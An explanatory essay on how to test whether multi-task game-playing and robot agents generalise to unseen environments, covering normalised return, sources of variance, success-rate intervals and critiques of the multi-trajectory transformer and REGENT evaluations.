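# Testing whether multi-task robot and game agents generalise to environments they were not trained on

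## What a claim of generalisation says and what makes it uncertain

A multi-task agent is a single trained program that plays many video games or carries out many robot tasks. Earlier systems usually needed a separate program for each. Developers train the agent on a fixed collection of games or tasks, often from recordings of experts, and then report how well it does on some that they left out. Success on these is called generalisation. It matters in practice because a household robot will have to work in kitchens that nobody recorded. Generalisation is hard to test because any test covers only a few new games or rooms, a limited number of attempts in each, and usually one or a few trained copies of the agent.

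Claims of generalisation often take a form like this invented example: "our agent reaches 0.6 normalised return on five unseen games after 20 demonstrations." Most of its terms are ambiguous.

### Agents, seeds and demonstrations

An agent's policy is the trained function that maps what the agent observes to its next action. The policy's weights depend partly on the training seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. A new seed therefore means a newly trained model, which can behave very differently. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes four copies of SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model (a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs actions). All four learned from the same 200 recorded episodes, but the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten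 test attempts.

"Our agent" may mean one checkpoint, the saved weights of one model at one moment of training, or the method that produced it. The checkpoint matters to someone who wants to download the model, but finding out whether the method works requires several training seeds, and a few may still mislead. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two reinforcement learning algorithms on five seeds each and obtained a p-value of 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the two algorithms had the same true performance.

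A rollout is one episode that the trained agent plays during testing, and an evaluation seed fixes the starting conditions of a rollout without any retraining. When a paper says only "seed", it can be unclear whether it means an evaluation seed or a training seed. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) reports 1,500 rollouts per model and test condition, in three groups with different evaluation seeds, but each reported condition comes from a single training run. The spread between the three groups therefore measures how much one policy's score depends on starting positions and on randomness in its choice of actions, but not how much the score would vary between training runs. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests each robot checkpoint in two separate sessions, states that estimating the variance between training seeds would require additional, independently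 trained policies.

An environment is a game, a simulated task or a physical scene in which an agent acts. In the invented claim, the environments are the five games. Many games use a program to generate levels, each with its own layout but the same rules. A thousand levels of one game are therefore one environment, and counting them as a thousand overstates the number of environments.

A demonstration is a recorded episode of an expert doing the task. "After 20 demonstrations" leaves open whether the agent got 20 for each game or 20 in all, and how they were used. The developers may have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on the recordings, or used in-context adaptation, which means giving it the recordings as input at test time without changing its weights. Either way, the games are unseen only with respect to the original training. A score at 20 demonstrations is also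 little evidence of how much the demonstrations helped, since the agent might have scored 0.55 with none. Testing this takes a demonstration sweep, which repeats the test with different numbers of demonstrations and plots the score against that number.

### Kinds of unseen

"Unseen" means absent from the data used to train the agent, and it needs a noun: an unseen what? The mildest case is a new starting position, such as a familiar carrot on a familiar table, ten centimetres to the left. Next comes an unseen level. Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels, is the standard example. In the protocol that *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes, the agent trains for 25 million steps on a fixed set of 200 levels and then plays levels from the full distribution. The difference between its training and test scores is the generalisation gap.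 (A small gap is no achievement in an agent that plays badly on both.)

The higher levels are unseen scenes and objects, then unseen tasks, and then unseen games, which have different rules and often use the same button for a different action. For robots, the highest level is a new body, such as a different arm or hand.

For robots, the middle of this ladder has many more steps. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 of them. It defines a task by its distribution of starting states, its instruction and its rule for success. A change to the task is visual if the first camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. If the original task is "put carrot on plate", changing the table's colour is purely visual, and rewording the instruction as "put the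 orange object on the plate" is purely semantic. Moving the carrot changes the image and the required movement, and replacing it with a zucchini changes the image, the movement and the instruction. Making the carrot heavier without changing how it looks is a behavioural change that cameras cannot detect in advance.

The ladder orders environments by how much has changed, not by difficulty. In their trials on real robots, Gao and colleagues found that openly available vision-language-action models often struggled with semantic changes, even though the models had learned from internet-scale text and the scene could stay exactly the same. They also point out that when a training set is very large, it is hard to say how much a test task differs from what the robot has practised. A credible test therefore starts with a held-out set, meaning environments that the developers deliberately kept out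 of training and used only for testing, and a statement of which rung that set is on. The five games in the invented claim could be unseen titles or familiar titles with unseen levels, and a result of 0.6 would be far more surprising for unseen titles.

### Normalised return

The return of an episode is the total reward the agent collects in it, in a game usually the points. Points from different games do not average sensibly, so researchers rescale them:

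normalised return = (score − random) / (expert − random)

An agent that presses buttons at random gets 0 and the expert gets 1. For Atari games, the most common test bed, the expert is a professional human player whose scores have served as fixed references for years. The formula puts all games on one scale but does not give them equal weight. If the expert barely beats the random player in a game, the denominator is tiny, so a small change in raw score changes the normalised score a lot.

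The table shows how the invented 0.6 could arise. The agent's scores are made up, but the reference scores are real. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives those for the first four games, and *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) gives those for Double Dunk, a basketball game.

| Game | Random | Expert | Agent | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
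| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 4.9 | 0.40 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 13.2 | 0.40 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.6 | 11.8 | 0.40 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −6.6 | 0.40 |
| Double Dunk | −18.55 | −16.4 | −15.5 | 1.42 |
| Mean | | | | 0.60 |

In four of the five games, the agent's score is 40% of the way from the random player's to the human expert's. The five-game mean is 0.60 because of Double Dunk, where the agent loses by 15.5 points, the human by 16.4 and the random player by 18.55. The agent's gain over the random player is divided by the gap between human and random, which is only 2.15 points in Double Dunk, so one more point there raises the mean by 0.09, compared with 0.007 in Breakout. If the agent had played Double Dunk at random, the mean would have been 0.32.

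This problem already appears in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari games as a benchmark. In one of its comparisons, one method looks dramatically superior on the average score entirely because of a single game, Zaxxon. Normalised scores also depend on the choice of expert. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) applies the usual formula to human world records and gets a median of 44 times the reference human and a mean of 993 times. A few games account for most of that mean, but a normalised return of 1 is evidently far below the best human play. Some authors prefer the median or the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores), which Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). With five games, it is simpler to report all five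 scores, and no information is lost.

### Four sources of chance

Suppose the scoring is sound. How far could the 0.6 move if somebody repeated the whole exercise? A simple model splits the score of one rollout into five parts:

score = mean + seed effect + environment effect + interaction + rollout noise

The seed effect is there because some training runs come out better in every game. Some games are easier for every copy of the agent, which is the environment effect. The interaction covers the case where one copy happens to be good at one particular game. Rollout noise is whatever still varies when the same weights play the same game again. Write A, B and C for the standard deviations of the seed effect, the environment effect and the interaction. With S training seeds, E environments and R rollouts for each pairing of a seed with an environment, the variance of the average score is

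A²/S + B²/E + C²/(SE) + noise²/(SER)

where "noise" is the standard deviation of the rollout noise. The divisors follow from one rule: an effect averages out only over independent draws of that effect. The average contains S·E·R rollouts but only E games, so B² gets divided by E however many rollouts there are. The square root of the sum is the standard error, and about two standard errors on either side of the average make a 95% interval.

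This example uses invented values of A = 0.05, B = 0.25, C = 0.10 and noise = 0.40, with three seeds, five games and 15 rollouts for each pairing. The table gives the four terms for that design and for three designs that take more effort.

| Design | Seed | Environment | Interaction | Noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seeds, 5 games, 15 rollouts | 0.0008 | 0.0125 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.12 |
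| 1,500 rollouts instead of 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0125 | 0.0007 | under 0.0001 | 0.12 |
| 30 seeds instead of 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.11 |
| 20 games instead of 5 | 0.0008 | 0.0031 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.07 |

With a standard error of 0.12, the claimed value could lie anywhere between about 0.36 and 0.84, and this range should be wider still because five games give only a rough estimate of B. Running a hundred times as many rollouts would reduce the standard error only from 0.121 to 0.118, while adding fifteen games would nearly halve it.

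The invented values are plausible. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) uses the same formula and measures its terms for a small network that learned to fetch a ball in a grid world, with 30 training seeds, 64 test maps and three repeat evaluations. The standard deviations are about 0.06 for the seed, 0.30 for the map, 0.14 for the interaction and 0.36 for the noise. Although the maps are all levels of one game, results vary more between maps than between training seeds. For a claim about new maps, the map term alone is too large to allow a precision of five percentage points, however many seeds are used.

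The same pattern appears on physical robots. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, had two robots, Spot and Stretch, open the doors and drawers of IKEA shelves with randomly generated layouts. Under their formula, repeating attempts on the same shelf cannot reduce the uncertainty below a level set by the number of different shelves. Spot opened 88% of the drawers across all layouts, and Stretch opened 64%. The order could reverse on small subsets of layouts, with Spot opening 65% on one subset and Stretch opening 71% on another.

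The environment term is not always the largest, though. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) splits the variance of reinforcement learning scores on tasks with continuous actions, and finds that differences between tasks make up about 75% of it for one family of methods but only 24–45% for another. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a setting in which the training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance and re-evaluation of a fixed checkpoint for none. It recommends controlling the draw of training data before the seed, but the four-term formula leaves out that source of chance. A small pilot with a few seeds and a few environments is the only way to know which term to spend the budget on.

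Which terms count towards the standard error depends on the claim. If the claim covers only the five listed games, they are not a sample from a larger set, so B²/E drops out. The standard error falls from 0.12 to 0.05, and the interval shrinks to roughly 0.51 to 0.69. The interaction term stays, because new training runs would be good at different games among the five. If the claim covers one checkpoint on those five games, only rollout noise remains. A claim about unseen games in general needs the full formula, and it also assumes that the five games were drawn at random from a large population of such games. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same assumption about test items for language models. Developers seldom pick held-out games at random, and if they pick games that resemble the training games, the average is biased in a way that is not reflected in the standard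 error.

The difference between two methods' scores is less uncertain when both methods play the same games, because a hard game lowers both scores and its effect cancels in the difference. With the invented values, the standard error of the difference is 0.17 if each method has its own five games and 0.07 if they share them. Gläßer and colleagues calculate that if their two robots shared half of the shelf layouts, the smallest gap on doors that the test could reliably detect would fall from 33 to 26 percentage points.

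The environment effect cancels fully only if a hard environment is equally hard for both methods. If one method copes with darkness and the other with clutter, part of the effect remains after the subtraction, and for a claim about new environments only more environments will reduce it. Sharing training seeds, by contrast, may not reduce the uncertainty at all. Reveron-Fonseca trained two network types on the same 30 seeds, and the interval around the gap between them (20.8 to 29.5 points) is about as wide as two unrelated sets of 30 runs would have given. The same seed gives unrelated initial weights in different architectures.

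### The interval for a success rate

Robot studies mostly report a success rate, the share of rollouts in which the robot completed the task. Some instead report task completion, the share of a task's intermediate steps the robot achieved. For one policy under one set of conditions, the standard error of a success rate p over n rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Near 50% success, that is about 14 percentage points to each side at 50 rollouts, 10 at 100 and 7 at 200. Halving the interval takes four times as many rollouts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a difference between 60% and 70% success over 20 trials may be sampling noise. The formula supports this, since the 95% interval around each rate extends more than 20 points to each side.

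This textbook interval is unreliable when counts are small. If a robot succeeds in ten rollouts out of ten, p = 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, even though ten trials can't show that the robot never fails. At nine out of ten, the interval runs from 71% to 109%. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even at 100 observations. Their subject is language models, but the same problem applies to any count of successes and failures.

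They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every true rate for which the observed count is within 1.96 standard errors of the expected count, with the standard error calculated from that true rate rather than the observed rate. The interval always stays between 0 and 100%, and its width is never zero. Ten successes in ten trials give an interval of 72% to 100%, and nine give 60% to 98%. In *Beyond Imitation*, one policy succeeded in 2 of 32 pick-and-place trials in each of two sessions, so the mean and spread across sessions are 6.25% ± 0%. The Wilson interval for the combined 4 successes in 64 trials is about 2% to 15%.

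Neither interval is safe to use on rollouts pooled from several environments or training runs, because both treat every rollout as an independent draw. In the worked example, treating the 225 rollouts as independent would give a standard error of 0.03 for a claim about new games, a quarter of the correct figure.

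## The multi-trajectory transformer: new levels against new games

Researchers have used Procgen, the suite of games with generated levels, to test agents on both unseen levels and unseen games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced its 16 small games, which include a maze, a side-scrolling shooter and several platform games. A single number determines each level's layout, artwork and enemy positions. In every game, the agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel image and chooses from the same 15 actions.

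### Unseen levels of a familiar game

Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the game's points. They varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and tested the agents on other levels. Agents trained on few levels did far better on those levels than on new ones, and closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough, even though there was more to memorise.

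In a second experiment, the agents played the levels in a fixed order, much as in an Atari game, and had to finish each level before moving on. They became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Cobbe and colleagues recommend 200 training levels, the number in the standard protocol, for the easy setting and 500 for the hard setting. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses the easy setting, but tests only on levels outside the training set.

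The gap between scores on training and test levels is hard to interpret without knowing what random play would score. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured this for eight of the games. In Heist, where the player steals a gem from behind a series of locks, agents trained for 25 million steps scored 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on new ones. Random play scored 3.54 and 3.15 on the same two sets. The trained agents' score on new levels was almost half their training score but no better than random play, so there is no sign that any of their skill carried over.

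Keshari also found that the score depends on how the agent picks its actions. In Miner, agents that sampled actions from their learned probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels, compared with 1.17 for random play. The same agents scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Of eleven published codebases that test Procgen agents on held-out levels, nine do not explicitly specify either rule at the point where they run the test.

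### Twelve games for training, four for testing

Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*. They trained one agent on 12 Procgen games and tested it on the other four: Climber, Jumper, Ninja and Plunder. For MiniHack, a collection of dungeon tasks built on the computer game NetHack, they also trained on 12 tasks and used four others for the main test.

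Their agent is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. It predicts the next action from a sequence of observations and actions. Earlier agents of this type typically trained on one episode at a time. Raparthy and colleagues joined several whole episodes of expert play into one long sequence and trained the network to predict every action in it. The agent is called a multi-trajectory transformer because a recorded episode is known as a trajectory.

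In the main experiments, every training sequence contained at least two episodes from the same level. The earlier episode helps predict the actions in the later one, so training encourages the network to use it. At test time, the researchers gave the agent expert demonstrations of the new game as input, and it played the next episode. Its weights stayed fixed, so this is in-context adaptation.

None of the four Procgen test games appears in the training data, but some closely resemble games that do. Climber, Jumper and Ninja are platform games, and so is CoinRun, one of the training games. In CoinRun the player runs past saws and chasms to reach a coin, and in Ninja the player jumps between ledges and avoids bombs to reach a mushroom.

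The overlap is greater in MiniHack, where the training set includes a 9 × 9 maze and two of the four main test tasks are larger mazes of the same type. Raparthy and colleagues acknowledge this. They measured how often the agent took the demonstrated action in states that also occurred in the demonstration. In the two larger mazes, this share was low but the agent still scored fairly well, so they conclude that it relied on what it had learned in training. Success in these two unseen tasks is therefore weak evidence that the agent can learn a new task from demonstrations.

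The same analysis covers eight tasks that the paper calls unseen. One is River-Narrow, where the agent has to push boulders into a river to cross it, but the appendix lists River-Narrow among the 12 training tasks. Either this analysis used a different training set or the agent had already trained on River-Narrow.

### Demonstrations from the test level

The demonstrations come from the same level the agent is tested on. Neither the game nor the level appears in the training data, but the agent has a recorded solution in its input before its first move. In Ninja, for example, the solution is a complete route across the ledges to the mushroom.

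An agent could therefore succeed by following the route and returning to it after small errors, without working out the rules of Ninja. This skill is useful for a factory robot that repeats a demonstrated movement at the same workbench, which needs little else, but it is narrower than learning a game from a few examples. To test the broader skill, researchers would have to take the demonstrations from some levels of the new game and run the rollouts on others.

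Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, reused the split into 12 training games and four held-out games. They tested several agents on training levels of the training games, new levels of the training games, and the held-out games. The agents received no expert demonstrations and could draw only on their own earlier attempts at the same task. No method improved from one attempt to the next. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since an agent's own failures are much less informative than an expert's solution, but it suggests that the expert's solution matters a great deal. Schmied and colleagues say it remains unclear how much such agents learn from their context and how much they copy from it.

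### Two controls against replay

Copying is a particular danger in Procgen because the same actions on the same level always lead to the same result. A program that ignored the screen and replayed the expert's key presses would get the expert's score.

The Atari benchmark had the same weakness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrates it with the Brute, an algorithm that exploits the games' determinism. The paper proposes a remedy called sticky actions, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Raparthy and colleagues set the probability of a repeat to 0.2 in their Procgen tests.

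A repeated action does no harm while the recording holds the same button down, but it makes the replay diverge from the recording at any step where the recorded action changes. If the recording has k such changes, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.8^k, which is 11% for ten changes and about 1% for twenty. One such divergence need not ruin an episode, but the agent then has to handle situations that are not in the recording.

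The second control is a baseline called the hashmap, a lookup table built from the same demonstrations. It lists each recorded state with the expert's action in that state, and the program plays that action whenever the current state is in the table. This would reproduce the expert's play if there were no sticky actions, but it fails whenever a sticky action leads to a state the expert never visited. An agent that clearly beats the table is doing more than exact copying.

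The multi-trajectory transformer beat the table on all four MiniHack tasks and on three of the four Procgen games. In the fourth, Plunder, the table was competitive and remained so when Raparthy and colleagues raised the probability of a repeat to 0.3, so the Plunder result is not evidence that the transformer did more than copy.

The table is also a weak baseline in the other games. Its entries are exact images, so if a slip leaves the player a few pixels from the recorded position, the table has no matching entry. Beating it shows that the agent tolerates small deviations, but a program that looked up the most similar recorded image might tolerate them too, and would be a stricter control.

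### The scores

Raparthy and colleagues tested on 100 levels of each Procgen game and 20 levels of each MiniHack task, with five rollouts per level. They report the mean and standard deviation over three training seeds. Their general description gives a range of one to seven demonstrations, but the charts in the 2024 conference version show up to seven for MiniHack and only up to four for Procgen. Both sweeps also include a test with no demonstrations. Scores generally rose with more demonstrations.

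The Procgen scores are low in absolute terms. The table gives the best ones, as listed by *REGENT* (2024), which reused them for a later comparison. It also gives the reference scores from Cobbe and colleagues, who obtained the lower reference by training a policy that could not see the screen.

| Game | Transformer, four demonstrations | Blind policy, easy setting | Blind policy, hard setting | Upper reference |
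|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper | 4.65 ± 0.28 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Ninja | 4.10 ± 0.35 | 3.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Climber | 1.85 ± 0.41 | 2 | 1 | 12.6 |
| Plunder | 2.50 ± 0.20 | 4.5 | 3 | 30 |

The easy setting is probably the right comparison, since Raparthy and colleagues trained their Procgen experts for 25 million steps, the length Cobbe and colleagues recommend for that setting. There, the agent scores clearly above the blind policy only on Jumper. Jumper gives a reward only for reaching a carrot, so a score of 4.65 out of 10 means the agent reached it in a little under half of its rollouts, with four recorded solutions of the same level in its input.

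The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, because the blind policy did not face sticky actions. It is more unfair for Plunder, because Raparthy and colleagues cut episodes off after 200 steps, which leaves less time to score. In a talk, Raileanu (2023), a co-author, answered the question of whether transformers can learn new tasks of this kind in context with "Yes, to some extent!"

### What three seeds and four games can support

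In a smaller experiment in MiniHack, Raparthy and colleagues trained two transformers on 100,000 levels of a single task, in which the agent crosses six rooms. The multi-trajectory transformer learned from sequences of several episodes, and the single-trajectory transformer from single episodes. They tested both in a labyrinth, with one demonstration each. The multi-trajectory transformer scored 0.780 ± 0.07 and the single-trajectory transformer −0.323 ± 0.05. Reaching the goal adds 1 point and each collision with a wall subtracts 0.01, so an agent that never reached the goal and hit a wall 32 times would score −0.32.

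Three seeds are enough to rule out luck in training, since the gap is 1.10 and its standard error is √((0.07² + 0.05²)/3), or about 0.05. But the experiment has only one training task and one test task, so it can't show how much the gap would vary between tasks. The single-trajectory transformer was also at a disadvantage, since none of its training sequences had contained a second episode. The result is good evidence that an agent has to be trained with demonstrations in its input before it can use them, but much weaker evidence of how well it would do in other new tasks.

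Three seeds are too few to establish smaller differences. Raparthy and colleagues trained one transformer on recordings made with sticky actions and one on recordings made without, and tested both in the labyrinth. Without sticky actions in the test, the first scored 0.96 ± 0.09 and the second 0.82 ± 0.17. With sticky actions, the scores were 0.85 ± 0.01 and 0.71 ± 0.13. They conclude that training with sticky actions is better. This may be true, but the difference is 0.14 in both tests, and a 95% interval around it runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. As a rule of thumb, two methods with three seeds each and a similar spread must differ by about 2.3 standard deviations for the difference to be significant at the usual level.

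The standard deviations are rough estimates because they are calculated from only three seeds. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation can be anywhere from half to six times the calculated value.

Having only four Procgen test games also limits the conclusions. If two methods were equally good, a given one would still win all four games 1 time in 16, or 6%, so even winning every game, counted game by game, falls just short of the usual 5% threshold. The transformer beat the lookup table in three of the four games if Plunder counts as a loss, and a record at least that good would happen by chance 31% of the time. The four MiniHack tasks add less evidence than four unrelated tasks would, because two are mazes of different sizes and the other two are versions of one memory task.

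An average over the four games would poorly predict performance on a fifth. The earlier worked example assumed a spread between games of 0.25 in normalised return. With four games, the environment term alone then gives the average a standard error of 0.125. *Vintix II* (2026), a later model that also learns from expert demonstrations in context, was tested on 46 held-out tasks in ten domains. If those tasks were independent draws with the same spread, the standard error would fall to 0.04, but tasks from the same domain tend to resemble each other, so the real improvement is smaller.

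## REGENT: held-out games and robot tasks with a growing number of demonstrations

The lookup table of Raparthy and colleagues works only when states match exactly, but a program can instead copy the action recorded in the most similar state. In December 2024, Kaustubh Sridhar and three colleagues reported that such a program, without training, matched or beat large trained agents in unseen games and simulated robot tasks. Their paper, *REGENT*, also introduces a trained agent of the same name, which starts from the copied action and learns to correct it. Each game or simulated task counts as one environment.

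### Gato and JAT in unseen games

Gato, a transformer from DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022), plays Atari games, captions images and stacks blocks with a real robot arm, all with one set of weights. Its developers kept four tasks out of training to see how efficiently it could learn them. Demonstrations were too long to fit in the model's input, so the developers fine-tuned it on them instead. As a control, they trained a network with random initial weights on the same demonstrations.

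Pretraining helped with swinging up a pole and an assembly task for a simulated arm. It did not help in Boxing, the only Atari game among the four tasks, where the network with random initial weights seemed to do better than every pretrained one. Gato's developers suspect Boxing looks too different from the rest of the training data. The often-repeated finding that Gato does not transfer to unseen Atari games is therefore based on one game.

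Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, released JAT, an open reproduction of Gato, and tested it on the tasks it had trained on. *REGENT* provides evidence that JAT fails in unseen games, reporting a normalised return of at most 0.01 in Pong, Alien and Ms. Pac-Man. This is unsurprising, since JAT had no demonstrations of these games. It is not strong in familiar Atari games either, as the version that the team retrained averaged 0.13 over 52 of them.

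A fairer comparison gives JAT the same recordings. Fine-tuning on them never raised its score above 0.04 in any of the three games, so the failure in Atari is real. In the robot tasks, the result depends on how JAT is fine-tuned. In one task, the arm has to put its gripper into a hole. The JAT version with the most training data scored 0.06 or below after three passes over the recordings at a low learning rate. The same model reached 0.63 with 75 recordings when the team instead trained only a small set of added weights for 1,000 steps. The copying program scored 0.56, so the paper's statement that this program outperforms every fine-tuned version of JAT is not quite right.

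### Copying with a correction

The copying program, Retrieve and Play (R&P), searches the recordings of the new environment at every step for the state closest to the current one and plays the action the expert took there. In the robot tasks, a state is a list of numbers, such as the positions of the gripper and the objects, and R&P measures closeness by the straight-line distance between two lists. For Atari, an off-the-shelf image recognition network first turns the screen into 512 numbers. For Procgen, R&P compares the images directly.

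REGENT retrieves the 19 nearest recorded states, and a transformer receives them with their actions and previous rewards, closest first. The agent then blends the transformer's output with the action that R&P would have copied:

REGENT's output = e^(−λd) × copied action + (1 − e^(−λd)) × transformer's output

Here d is the distance to the nearest recorded state, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ is 10. At d = 0 the agent only copies. The two parts have equal weight at about d = 0.07, and at d = 0.3 the copied action has a weight of 5%.

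For a robot arm, the actions are numbers and the formula averages them. For a game, it mixes two sets of probabilities. The "copied action" then puts all its probability on the expert's button at d = 0 and spreads it evenly over all buttons at d = 1. In Atari, with 18 possible actions and d = 0.1, the copied action contributes 0.33 to the final probability of the expert's button. If the agent plays the most probable action, it will choose a different button only when the transformer rates that button more than 52 percentage points above the expert's. At d = 0.3, a gap of 4 points is enough.

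The REGENT paper reports that the agent performs like a random agent in unseen environments if the copied action is removed from the formula. The transformer still has the 19 recorded states and their actions in its input, but evidently can't use them to play well by itself. It has learned to improve on a copied action, which is a narrower skill than learning a new game from examples.

### A held-out list that others had published

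In the main experiment, the team held out five tasks from Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, five Atari games, and two MuJoCo tasks, in which a simulated body runs or hops. REGENT trained on the other 45 Meta-World tasks, 52 other Atari games, nine other MuJoCo tasks and 39 tasks from BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. The benchmark's makers recommend the five Meta-World tasks for testing. The five Atari games come from the multi-game decision transformer, an earlier agent, and the team chose the two MuJoCo tasks itself.

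A team that picks its own held-out environments could try twenty and report only the five where its agent does best, or avoid games where it expects the agent to do badly. Using a list that others have already published prevents both, provided the team reports results for the whole list.

It does not stop a team from tuning its agent to the list. The *REGENT* team compared several context lengths, orderings and distance measures in the held-out environments themselves, and found that its own choices did best overall. If the team based those choices on such results, the scores are somewhat too high as estimates of performance on a new game.

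A published list of held-out environments also gives little information about how new they are. Two of the held-out Meta-World tasks are locking and unlocking a door, and the training set includes opening and closing one. All 50 tasks use the same arm and the same format for observations and actions. Two of the five Atari games, Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, are similar maze games. Every held-out environment comes from a suite that REGENT also trained on, and the team leaves new suites to future work.

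The MuJoCo tasks are the hardest test because each has a new body. R&P averaged 0.164 on them and REGENT 0.008, so the trained agent did worse than the copying program inside it. The formula may explain this, because it gives most of the weight to the transformer unless the nearest recorded state is very close, and the transformer's training on other bodies may be no use here. Fine-tuning REGENT on the recordings raised its average to 0.171, about what R&P scored without any training.

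### Counting recordings or recorded states

For Meta-World, the team repeated the test with 25, 50, 75 and 100 demonstrations. Atari episodes vary so much in length that the team counted recorded states instead, aiming for at least 10,000, 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000. For example, six recordings of Alien contain 27,692 states, while sixteen recordings of Pong contain 26,400.

Whether to count states or episodes depends on the purpose. The number of states determines how much material R&P can search, but neighbouring states in an episode are nearly identical, so 12,759 states from three games of Alien show only three ways of playing it. Someone who has to record robot demonstrations by hand will care more about the number of episodes, because they have to set up the scene again for each one. The paper reports both numbers in its appendix, which takes no extra work.

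The table shows normalised returns for three of the environments. The expert here is the trained agent that produced the recordings, so these scores are not comparable with scores relative to a human player.

| Environment | Recordings | R&P | REGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-lock (Meta-World) | 25, 50, 75, 100 | 0.58, 0.55, 0.63, 0.64 | 0.73, 0.81, 0.85, 0.85 |
| Pong | 7, 10, 13, 16 | 0.08, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.08, 0.20, 0.23, 0.25 |
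| Alien | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09 |

In door-lock, REGENT gains 0.12 between 25 and 75 recordings and nothing after that. Results on the unseen Atari games Pong, Alien and Ms. Pac-Man differ too much for an average to describe any of them. In Pong, R&P and REGENT both improve between seven and ten recordings, and then only REGENT continues to improve. Its best return, 0.25, is still poor. If the expert wins nearly every point, that means losing by about ten points, or roughly 21 to 11. In Alien, doubling the recordings makes almost no difference, and both agents stay below a tenth of the expert's level. In Ms. Pac-Man, the other maze game, R&P reaches 0.82 and REGENT 0.86 with ten recordings.

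The Meta-World tests start at 25 demonstrations, which is too many to show how the curves begin. R&P already scores 0.58 in door-lock with 25, so most of the gain from demonstrations on that task comes somewhere between 0 and 25. The team did not test that range, though it would probably matter most to someone who wants to teach a robot a new task.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect rising curves by deriving a limit on how far REGENT can fall short of the expert. If an episode has H steps and D is the largest distance from any possible state to its nearest recorded state, the limit is the smaller of H and H²(1 − e^(−λD)). More recordings reduce D and therefore the limit. But a recorded game of Pong has about 1,650 steps, and at that length the second expression is smaller than H only if D is below 0.00006. The theorem therefore supports the direction of the curves but guarantees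 nothing at realistic distances. Its proof also assumes that the expert's policy has the form of the blending formula, which the theorem doesn't state as a condition.

### Rollouts, seeds and missing games

Each score is based on 100 rollouts in Meta-World and 15 in Atari. For REGENT and some of its rivals, the paper reports the mean and standard deviation across three models trained with different seeds. The scores for JAT without fine-tuning, JAT with full fine-tuning and the network trained from scratch have no standard deviation and apparently come from one training run each. R&P requires no training and so has no training seed, but its scores still contain rollout noise, which the paper does not quantify.

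With three seeds, a 95% interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side. For REGENT in door-lock with 100 recordings (0.85 ± 0.028), the interval is 0.78 to 0.92, well above R&P's 0.64. In Pong with sixteen recordings (0.25 ± 0.047), it is 0.13 to 0.37, which includes R&P's 0.18, so REGENT's apparent advantage there could be due to chance in training.

The main figure leaves out two of the five held-out Atari games, Space Invaders and StarGunner. According to the text, their episodes are about ten times as long as Pong's and all methods had trouble with them. The team discloses the omission, but leaving the games out weakens the protection that the published list provided. The two MuJoCo tasks are in a separate figure, so the average returns in the paper's main table (0.602 for REGENT and 0.473 for R&P) cover only eight of the twelve held-out environments. If both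 agents scored zero in the two missing games, the averages over all twelve would be about 0.40 and 0.34, and REGENT's lead would be 0.06 instead of 0.13.

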